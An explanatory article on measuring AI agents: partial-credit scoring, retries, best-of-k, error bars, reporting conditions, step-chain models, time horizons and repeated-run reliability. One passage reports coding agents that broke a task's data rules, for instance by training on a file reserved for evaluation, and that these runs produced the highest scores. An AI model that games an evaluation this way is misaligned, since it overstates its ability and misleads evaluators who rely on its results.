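Feedback had a statistically clear effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On the exam, models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90% of the total gain. They were mostly giving short answers, learning that these were wrong and trying again. Allowing retries after feedback is a fair way to test a coding agent that can run its own tests, but people who ask hard questions about ancient history don't have an answer key to check each attempt against.

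The gains without feedback may partly reflect the scoring rule, which counted a run as a success if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

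On four of the five benchmarks, the feedback showed only whether the model had finished. On HealthBench, it showed the points earned out of the possible total. No model earned full marks there, so the feedback never ended a run, and nearly all the runs ended with repeated answers. AISI's feedback showed only whether the task was complete, so the step counts on The Last Ones come from agents that couldn't see their scores.

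Both kinds of feedback can affect when an agent stops. In the eight-step example, telling an agent whether it has finished gives it a reason to continue if it hasn't and lets it stop before it breaks something if it has. An agent that sees "5 of 8" also knows roughly how much is left. It can try things until the number goes up, which makes the task easier than it would be without a running score, but it might also stop at 7 of 8 and accept an incomplete result.

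*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) examines agents that spend hours on a series of graded attempts and see their score after each one. Many quit with much of their budget unused. They tended to stop just after a graded submission, even one that hadn't improved the score, and the current score didn't predict when they would stop. So these agents don't seem to have been weighing whether more work was worthwhile. Starting a new run with the leftover budget whenever an agent quit raised scores by 4.4 points on the AutoLab benchmark and 3.5 on the FrontierSWE benchmark.

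Other agents have the opposite problem and carry on after solving the task. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) evaluates intermediate versions of coding agents' work, since a final score can't show when a solution first appeared. Later changes can help one model and harm another, so stopping every agent as soon as its tests pass might raise some scores and lower others. Time limits also stop agents that would have kept going. Li and colleagues found that their agents often ran out of time after making partial progress.

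### Mean, best and worst run

When an agent runs each task several times, benchmark designers also have to choose which runs to report. In the eight-step example, the mean is 62.5%, the best run is 100% and the worst is 37.5%.

Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, define a best-of-k version of the subtask completion rate, which they call MaxProgressRate@k. For T tasks with k runs at each:

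MaxProgressRate@k = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_T) / T

where mᵢ is the highest share of subtasks that the agent completed in any of its k runs at task i. If a run counted as 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything less, the same formula would give pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

The value depends heavily on k. The table averages the best and worst scores over every possible choice of k runs from the five in the example:

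| Runs chosen (k) | Average best score | Average worst score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 48.8% |
| 3 | 85.0% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 92.5% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 37.5% |

An evaluator could raise the agent's best score from 76% to 100% just by running it more times. More runs also lower the worst score, so neither score means much unless the evaluator reports the number of runs, k.

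Best-of-k scores can also reach a ceiling, as AISI's best-run scores did on The Last Ones. Chong and colleagues ran six older models 20 times on each task in an easy airline-booking set, with a language model playing an expert customer. Five of the six had a best-of-20 score of 1.00, although their means ranged from 0.65 to 0.95. The sixth, GPT-4o mini, scored lower than Mistral Large on best-of-20 (0.90 against 1.00) but higher on average (0.70 against 0.65). The set probably had only five tasks, since every pass rate on it is a multiple of 0.2.

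The highest-scoring run is also the one most likely to have broken the rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent software and model 52 times, for a total of 312 runs. Ten runs broke the task's rules on data, for instance by training on a file reserved for evaluation, and these included the seven with the highest scores. Excluding the ten runs lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but barely changed the differences between the combinations' average scores. Anyone publishing a best run should first check its log for rule violations.

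Choosing the best of several honest runs can still be a good policy. The median result rose from 0.741 with one attempt to 0.749 with three and 0.755 with ten. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad runs, as going from one attempt to ten improved the 5th percentile about three times as much as the 95th. Choosing the best run works when the user can tell which result is best, as these researchers could by scoring each program on the evaluation file.

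Evaluators can use a fixed budget for one long run or split it across several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that could use the whole budget with ten runs limited to a tenth of it each, counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Ten short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from the split, and three of them did worse with ten short runs on FrontierMath. Splitting is poorly suited to long tasks with many dependent steps, since a tenth of the budget may not get any run past the early steps.

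### Error bars

Results vary between runs even when nothing about the test changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested six agents at two settings on 500 software bugs. They repeated the whole benchmark ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 runs. An agent's highest and lowest success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimize randomness in the model's word choices. In one pair of runs, the model produced identical text for 93 tokens, then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. Only the second run fixed the bug.

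A common rule of thumb estimates how many runs an evaluator needs to detect a difference between two agents:

runs per agent ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With Bjarnason and colleagues' median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 repeats of the benchmark, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. In the eight-step example, the standard deviation is 1.87 steps, so detecting a one-step difference would take about 56 runs of each agent.

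Few evaluators do that many runs. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared averages of three runs, the weaker of two agents built on the same model scored higher in 28% to 44% of possible draws.

The usual 95% interval for the mean in the eight-step example runs from 33% to 92%. Even that assumes roughly bell-shaped variation, which five runs are too few to check. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that such intervals are unreliable on small benchmarks, including when evaluators adjust them for related questions.

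More runs of the same task narrow the interval but can't show how the agent would do on a different task. Ten runs of The Last Ones measure how much a model's progress varies on that network, but another company's network might have a difficult stretch in a different place. In the flight-delay study, the same programs kept only a third of their improvement when scored on flights from the following year.

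In its February 2026 guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for the wider set are larger because they allow for the choice of questions, so two models can differ clearly on a benchmark without differing clearly on the wider set.

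For T tasks with R runs each, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the mean) for similar tasks is:

standard error = √(B² / T + W² / (T × R))

Here B is the standard deviation of the tasks' true average scores and W is the standard deviation of runs at a single task. Suppose B is 25 points and W is 20, and an evaluator can afford 100 runs:

| How the evaluator uses 100 runs | Standard error for these exact tasks | Standard error for similar tasks |
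|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 20 tasks, 5 runs each | 2.0 points | 5.9 points |
| 1 task, 100 runs | 2.0 points | 25.1 points |

Spreading the runs over more tasks is better for a general claim, but an evaluator needs at least two runs of some tasks to estimate W.

An evaluator can estimate a confidence interval by resampling, using the bootstrap. A program draws tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, then draws runs for each chosen task in the same way and calculates the score. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. *GraSP* (2026) describes a similar procedure with 10,000 resamples, which draws the runs first and then the tasks, and compares two methods on the same draws each time. It also warns that treating every run as independent would make the uncertainty look too small. If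 a benchmark has only one task, the bootstrap can't estimate how much scores vary between tasks, because every draw returns that task.

Twenty tasks with ten subtasks each don't provide 200 independent results, because an agent that gets stuck at step three usually misses the next seven as well. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular benchmarks. Resampling whole runs instead of single subtasks avoids treating the subtasks as independent.

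### What to print beside a score

Published results often leave out the conditions needed to compare them. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on their seven benchmarks, including papers, company announcements and leaderboards:

| Test condition | Sources that did not state it |
|---|---|
| Step limit | 93% |
| Cost limit | 93% |
| Time limit | 77% |
| Token limit | 69% |
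| Runs per task | 56% |
| Submissions allowed per run | 46% |

Some of these tests may have had no cost or step limit, but a reader can't tell "no limit" from "not stated".

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, had similar findings. It covered about 102,000 reported results, and every entry for an agent benchmark lacked the run limits and the evaluation plan. Its database draws on leaderboards and automatic converters, so it may have missed details in a paper's appendix. Several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. The audit did not allow for variation between runs, so some of these differences will be due to chance.

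NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance on running and reporting such tests in January 2026, but following it is voluntary. For two subtask scores to be comparable, each report needs to state at least:

- the exact model, its reasoning setting and the agent software around it
- the limits on tokens, steps, time and cost, including "none" where there was no limit
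- how many submissions the agent could make, and whether it learned that it had finished, saw partial scores or got no feedback
- whether the score comes from the first, last or best submission
- the number of tasks and of runs per task, and whether the score is a mean, a best or a worst
- the interval, and whether it covers only these tasks or similar ones too

Two complete reports may still use different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the score as a curve over a range of budgets. If one evaluator stopped at 5 million tokens and another at 50 million, a reader could use the curves to compare the two models at 5 million, as long as the other conditions matched.

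## How step success relates to finishing the whole task

Even when two reports match in every condition, their average scores don't show how often an agent finishes the whole task. If an agent completes 48% of a 32-step task on average, a simple model of how runs fail can roughly estimate how often it completes all 32 steps. Several well-known arguments about AI progress depend on the same model, so readers need to know when the model is inaccurate.

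### A chain of equal steps

Suppose that a task has n steps in a fixed order, that an agent has the same chance p of completing each step it reaches, and that its run ends at the first failure. The agent gets through the first step with probability p, the first two with probability p², and all n with probability pⁿ. Adding up these chances gives the average number of steps completed:

chance of finishing = pⁿ

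mean steps completed = p + p² + … + pⁿ = p(1 − pⁿ) / (1 − p)

For a task with 32 steps, this gives:

| Chance of completing each step (p) | Mean steps completed | Share of the 32 steps | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 27% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 48% | 19% |
| 0.975 | 21.7 | 68% | 44% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 85% | 72% |
| 0.999 | 31.5 | 98% | 97% |

An agent that succeeds at 95% of the steps it attempts completes less than half the task on average and finishes it about a fifth of the time. The steps after a failure count as missed even though the agent never tried them. A paper that reports 95% step success and one that reports 48% subtask completion could therefore be describing the same agent.

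Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of finishing it. An agent that finishes 72% of 32-step tasks would finish about 53% of 64-step ones.

The formula also gives the longest task that an agent can finish with a chosen probability s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write it as:

number of steps ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

At a 50% success rate on the whole task, a per-step accuracy of 99% allows 69 steps, and 99.5% allows 138. An improvement of half a percentage point on a single-step test doubles the length of task the agent can complete at that success rate. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

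### When steady improvement looks sudden

If the first model has a p of 0.80 and each new model fails half as often per step as the one before, the failure rate per step falls from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, while the share of 32-step runs completed rises from 0.1% to 3%, 19%, 44% and 67%. An evaluator with ten runs per model would probably see no successes from the first two models, then a rapid rise in the success rate. The mean number of steps completed before the first failure would show the early improvement, because it more than doubles between those two models.

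Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a similar argument about language models in 2023. Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as abilities that smaller models lack and that appear suddenly past a certain size. Some of these reports used exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so each token of the answer is like a step in a task. In one of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples, reproduced in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy in the GPT-3 family appears to jump with model size when the answers are long.

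Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly gradual improvement when they switched to smoother measures. But they allowed that some real jumps might exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

Other researchers have found jumps that all-or-nothing scoring can't explain, because they remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training and recorded the probability they gave to the right answer on two multiple-choice benchmarks, which can rise smoothly. That probability began to rise sharply only after the models' training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, had fallen below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models with different random seeds to add numbers, and their scores formed separate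 clusters even on a continuous measure.

Another reply, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), accepts the arithmetic but points out that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. For a company that wants to move a database, the sudden change is real, because it has little use for an agent that gets through nine steps on average and finishes 3% of the time, but it might well use one that finishes 72% of the time.

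### Steps of unequal difficulty

Real tasks have hard steps and easy ones. To allow for this, an evaluator can calculate each step's success rate among only the runs that reached it. In the eight-step example from the start, where the runs completed 8, 5, 5, 4 and 3 steps, the rates are:

| Step | Runs that reached it | Runs that completed it | Success rate among those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
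| 1 to 3 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 7 and 8 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

When runs end at their first failure, multiplying each step's completion rate among the runs that reach it gives exactly the success rate for the whole task. The runs that complete one step are the runs that reach the next, so the numerator of each rate cancels the denominator of the next. With step rates of 4/5, 3/4 and 1/3, the success rate is 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/5, or 20%.

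Multiplying the steps' success rates, each measured across all five runs, gives only 0.4%. This is too low because it counts the same early failures again at every later step.

The rates in the table also show how much improving particular steps would raise the success rate for the whole task. Making steps four and five perfect would raise it from 20% to 33%. Improving only step six, from one in three to two in three, would raise it to 40%, provided the extra runs also get through steps seven and eight, which only one run has reached.

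Using a single value of p for every step hides a bottleneck like this. Matching the example's mean of five steps requires a p of 0.894, at which 41% of runs would finish, twice the true figure. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps on AISI's 32-step range, and the same calculation predicts that 46% of its runs would finish. Three of its ten runs did, although ten runs are too few to rule out 46%.

### Subtasks that succeed or fail together

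If some tasks are easier than others, an agent's successful steps cluster in the easy ones, so it finishes more tasks than its average step success rate suggests. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) measured this effect in 2,620 dialogues in which an assistant uses software tools to look things up for a simulated user.

Each dialogue has three requests, and the first is deliberately vague. In one dialogue, the user asks when a big game is, and the agent has to find out that the user means a Los Angeles Lakers game in October. A judge model usually decides whether the agent resolved each request. A failure doesn't end the dialogue, so the requests are related subtasks rather than a strict chain.

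Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the nine agents, resolved 69.6% of requests and completed 39.8% of dialogues. If its requests had succeeded independently, it would have completed 34% of dialogues (0.696³). All nine agents exceeded their rates calculated this way, by about 6 to 8 percentage points.

Opus resolved 74.7% of first requests, 65.4% of second ones and 68.6% of third ones. Multiplying those rates gives almost the same 34%, so differences between the three requests don't explain the gap. Gholami and colleagues suggest that some problems are harder throughout, or that agents finding the right tool early tend to keep succeeding.

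With those three rates, Opus could have completed anywhere from 9% to 65% of dialogues. The figure would be 9% if its failures were spread over as many dialogues as possible, and 65% if they were concentrated in as few as possible. A request rate of about 70% therefore only loosely limits how often an agent finishes the whole task, even with three subtasks.

In ToolTurns, the two counts rank the nine agents almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97 and only two pairs of adjacent agents swapping places. On Li and colleagues' much longer command-line tasks, the correlation was 0.74. A ToolTurns task has only three requests, so an agent has few ways to earn much partial credit without finishing. The close match may not hold for tasks with dozens of parts.

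All nine agents did worse on both follow-up requests than on the first. Part of this decline may come from the scoring rather than from agents getting worse as a conversation goes on, because the judge saw only the tool results for the current request. An agent that correctly reused something it had looked up earlier could look as if it had made the answer up. Gholami and colleagues have not established how much of the decline comes from this.

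### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's chance of success can also change during a run. To study this, Sinha and colleagues built a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to numbers. On every turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

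Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to find out why. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more wrong answers in the history. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but they still did worse when the history contained mistakes that looked like their own.

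Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Current agents mostly use reasoning models, so the effect may matter less than it did in 2025. But it may persist on realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs on three other benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures involved something similar, such as an agent repeating a mistake until it got stuck.

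In the same study, the reasoning model GPT-5 could complete sums of up to 2,176 steps in a single turn at least 80% of the time. The limit was 432 steps for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are also reasoning models. Under the chain model, those lengths correspond to one error in about 9,800 steps, 1,900 steps and 540 steps. An evaluator would need thousands of single-step questions to detect these differences.

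In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that the formula pⁿ can fit the overall results fairly well even when step accuracy p changes within runs. Mittal tested nine older models on four kinds of artificial task at several lengths. The pⁿ curve fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in the long runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

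In one of Mittal's tasks, the agent follows a hidden trail and has to inspect each point to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with eight points. If its chance of success at each point were constant, it would have succeeded in 76% of runs with sixteen points, but it succeeded in only 13%. The percentages suggest only about 15 runs at each length, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

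An average step success rate can mislead about how often agents finish the whole task. Mittal reports a mean step reliability of 0.61 and projects a 42% success rate on eight-step tasks, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2%. The projection probably averages separate predictions for each model and task, some close to 100% and others close to zero. This method is better because averaging the step rates first hides the high rates that let some agents finish.

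A step can also become harder just because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested Qwen3-8B on 100 chains of simple arithmetic, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got all the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version (87%) but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one (72%).

In a follow-up experiment, most of this effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and little from having to produce more answers. Predicting success on a longer task from p measured on a short one may therefore give too high an estimate, even if every step looks the same.

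### Estimating successes too rare to observe

Safety evaluators sometimes need to know whether an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing a dangerous task. Running the whole task thousands of times may cost too much. Phuong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed a milestone method that uses conditional rates instead. The evaluator divides the task into ordered milestones and starts separate runs at each one, as if the agent had already completed everything before it. Then:

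estimated chance of finishing = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_m

where r₁ is the success rate on the first milestone, r₂ the rate on the second, and so on up to the last of the m milestones.

Suppose a task has two milestones, and an agent has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each. Its chance of finishing is 1 in 400. An evaluator who ran the whole task 100 times would see no successes 78% of the time, and about 95 of the runs would end at the first milestone, providing no data on the second. Running each milestone 100 times takes roughly the same computing power, and the resulting estimate of the agent's chance of finishing has less than one-ninth the variance.

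The method can still be wrong if the milestones don't cover every way to finish the task. Researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety, tested the method on ten tasks involving the command line, short programs, logic and mathematics. The tasks were easy enough to measure the true success rate directly. The researchers ran each milestone and whole task 100 times, mostly with GPT-4o.

A run first counted as finished only if the agent had passed every milestone in order. On nine of the ten tasks, the true completion rate fell within the method's 97.5% interval. On the tenth, only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and all seven did it badly, which made the second milestone harder for the runs that started from their work. When runs started from a solution written by a person instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, above the true rate of 1%.

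The researchers then counted a run as successful if it reached the right final answer, which is usually what matters. By this measure, the true success rate fell outside the method's interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the method's estimates were generally too low. Agents had found routes that the milestones left out. One solved a speed problem in marathons per hour when the milestone was in kilometres per hour. In another task, an agent that had failed the earlier milestones still had a one in twelve chance of guessing a later answer.

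In a safety test, underestimating an agent's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it. The method suits tasks with only one sensible order, such as downloading Bitcoin software, creating a wallet and then generating an address. For a task that can be done in many ways, a low estimate is weak evidence that an agent can't do it.

Phuong and colleagues also estimate the agent's chance of success on milestones it never passes. For each action, a human expert goes through the agent's possible next actions, from most to least likely, and picks the first one that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the action in position i, the researchers multiply the estimated chance of success by 1 / (i × (i + 1)).

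This halves the estimate at every action, even when the agent's first choice is always right. Ten trivial actions would cut the estimate by a factor of about 1,000, although they hardly change the real chance of finishing. The result may show that one agent needs less help than another on the same task, but it isn't a usable probability.

### Time horizons

Another way to measure gradual progress is to score each task as pass or fail and vary the task length. METR, the research non-profit behind RE-Bench, introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, records whether the agent succeeds, and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need only ten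 minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

The best agent in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 7 months, but that figure covered the whole period since 2019.

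Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortened the time horizon by a factor of four to six across the models in METR's 2025 study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was only 15 minutes. Both horizons were growing at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%. The required success rate therefore affects what an agent seems ready to do today much more than it affects how fast the horizon grows.

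A four- to sixfold gap corresponds to about seven to nine months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. If the gap and the trend both hold, agents next summer will succeed 80% of the time on tasks they complete half the time now.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the gap. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time. This is the chain model with minutes in place of steps. For a task that takes a person t minutes, and an agent with a 50% horizon of h minutes:

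chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

If an agent is equally likely to fail at every point in a task, its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. The 80% horizon, where it succeeds 80% of the time, should be 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that would be 19 minutes, which is reasonably close to METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

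METR fits a different curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A fourfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons corresponds to a b of 1, and a sixfold gap to a b of 0.77. The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the possibilities are:

| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
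|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| METR's curve with a fourfold gap | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| METR's curve with a sixfold gap | 4.5 hours | 4 minutes |

METR says it has too little data to measure very high success rates with confidence, so the last column shows how uncertain those rates are and is not a forecast. Under all three assumptions, though, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour.

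Ord noticed that people don't fit the constant-rate model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's text gives the prediction as 6.25%, which understates the gap.) People may be better at noticing and correcting their mistakes, or the result may come from mixing people of different ability.

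By 2026 Ord had decided that agents' failure rates aren't constant either but decline as a task goes on, a view Zhao quotes. This seems to contradict both Sinha and colleagues and Mittal, who observed step accuracy falling.

Zhao shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths aren't enough to tell whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task or whether some tasks are just harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of half the tasks and a 50% chance for the other half. It succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. Its failure rate appears to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second and 19% in the third, although it is constant within every task. This happens because most early failures are on hard tasks, so a growing share of the remaining runs are on easy ones.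 Subtask scoring is one way to tell the two explanations apart, because it records where runs fail within a task.

Time horizons also become less precise as agents improve, because there are fewer long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The times humans take to complete the tasks are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

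Equal multiples of human time don't represent equal increases in difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly increased as human completion time rose from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Subtask scores have the same problem when they give equal points for steps of unequal difficulty.

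A time horizon needs many tasks of different lengths, while a subtask completion rate can show progress on a single long one. AISI uses both for computer security. On its shorter tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes under the token limit. AISI had only two ranges in May 2026, too few to estimate a horizon, so it counted steps on The Last Ones. An agent that completed 31 of the 32 steps there would get no credit in a time horizon estimate, but the step count would show how close it came to finishing.

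## What subtask scores leave out about reliability

An agent that completes 31 of 32 steps has come close to finishing once. Anyone planning to rely on it also needs to know whether it would get that far again and whether nearly finished work is useful to them. Subtask scores usually show neither, and they may not reflect harm the agent did along the way.

### Succeeding more than once

Researchers measure repeated success with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent finishes a task with probability p and its runs are independent:

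pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark averages these values over its tasks. With a single run, both equal the success rate, which is why many papers call the success rate pass@1. In the eight-step example, one of the five runs finished. If two of those five are drawn at random, the chance that both finished is zero, and the chance that at least one finished is 40%.

Two agents can have the same average task and subtask completion rates and still behave very differently. For example, agent A might always finish six of ten tasks and never finish the other four, while agent B finishes each of the ten tasks 60% of the time. Both complete half of a task's subtasks whenever they fail to finish it.

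| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask completion rate | 80% | 80% |
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@4 | 60% | 97% |
| pass^4 | 60% | 13% |

A company could give agent A the six tasks it can do and keep the other four for its staff. It couldn't safely hand any of the ten to agent B. But B would be the better choice for someone who can run an agent several times and recognise a good result.

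Real scores hide the same kind of variation. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, one agent using GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in both of two runs through the same 278 tasks. But the outcome changed on 48 tasks (17.3%), with 24 going from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. The agent therefore passed 44% of the tasks both times and 61% at least once.

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k in June 2024 to measure how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. According to Sierra, the company that made the benchmark, agents built on models such as GPT-4 finished fewer than half the tasks, and their pass^8 was only about 25%. *Beyond pass@1* gives GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks as 61%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The actual 25% was much higher because some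 tasks were easy enough for GPT-4o to complete nearly every time.

Scores on this family of tests have risen a lot. *GRADUS* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 90% and a pass^3 of 82% on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. (A pass^3 isn't comparable with a pass^8, since three successes in a row are easier than eight.) The gap between single-run and repeated success returned with harder tasks. In τ-Knowledge, which Sierra released in March 2026, agents have to find the relevant rules in a knowledge base. At release, GPT-5.2 finished 25.5% of tasks in a single run and 9.3% in all four runs.

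The best current evidence comes from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They tested 18 models on 507 business-support tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran every task 20 times. A program checked the final records, and a run passed only if every required change was there and nothing else had changed. The last column below divides pass^20 by the success rate, which gives roughly the share of a model's successes that came from tasks it never failed:

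| Model | Success rate | pass^20 | Share of successes on tasks it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points in single runs but by 30 points when all 20 runs must succeed. Opus is closer to agent A in the invented example, and Kimi-K3 is closer to agent B. Qwen3.8-27B finished 89% of the tasks at least once, so on most tasks it failed in only some of the runs.

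An agent with a small lead in single-run success rate can fall behind when runs are repeated. On the CAR-bench leaderboard, GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 68% to 67% in single runs but trails it by 53% to 58% on pass^3.

A low pass^k can mean either that an agent is erratic or that it can't do the task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests decisions in multi-stage analysis, reports pass@3 next to pass^3 for this reason. It also reports the spread, the gap between an agent's highest and lowest scores in three attempts at the same task. Any benchmark with partial credit and repeated runs could report the spread without additional runs. In the eight-step example, the spread would be five steps, since the best run completed eight and the worst completed three.

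### Reworded requests and misplaced confidence

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one kind of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. They measured these with twelve metrics on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models ran each task five times on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks, and on 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. (Earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.)

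Their measure of consistency, for an agent that finishes a task in a share p of its runs, is:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

In the invented example, agent A scores 1 because it always gets the same result on a given task, and agent B scores 0.04. The real models scored low. Over two years of releases, overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

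The formula could explain part of that disappointing trend. An agent that fails a task every time also scores 1 for consistency. If a new version succeeds at that task half the time, its score falls to 0, even though the new version is better. Consistency can therefore appear not to improve while agents are learning to do new tasks some of the time.

The robustness tests avoid this problem because they compare each agent's success rate with its rate under normal conditions. Rabanser and colleagues injected tool errors, changed data formats and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models handled the errors and new formats well, but many did worse with reworded instructions. A benchmark that always uses the same wording would not reveal this, however finely it divides the task.

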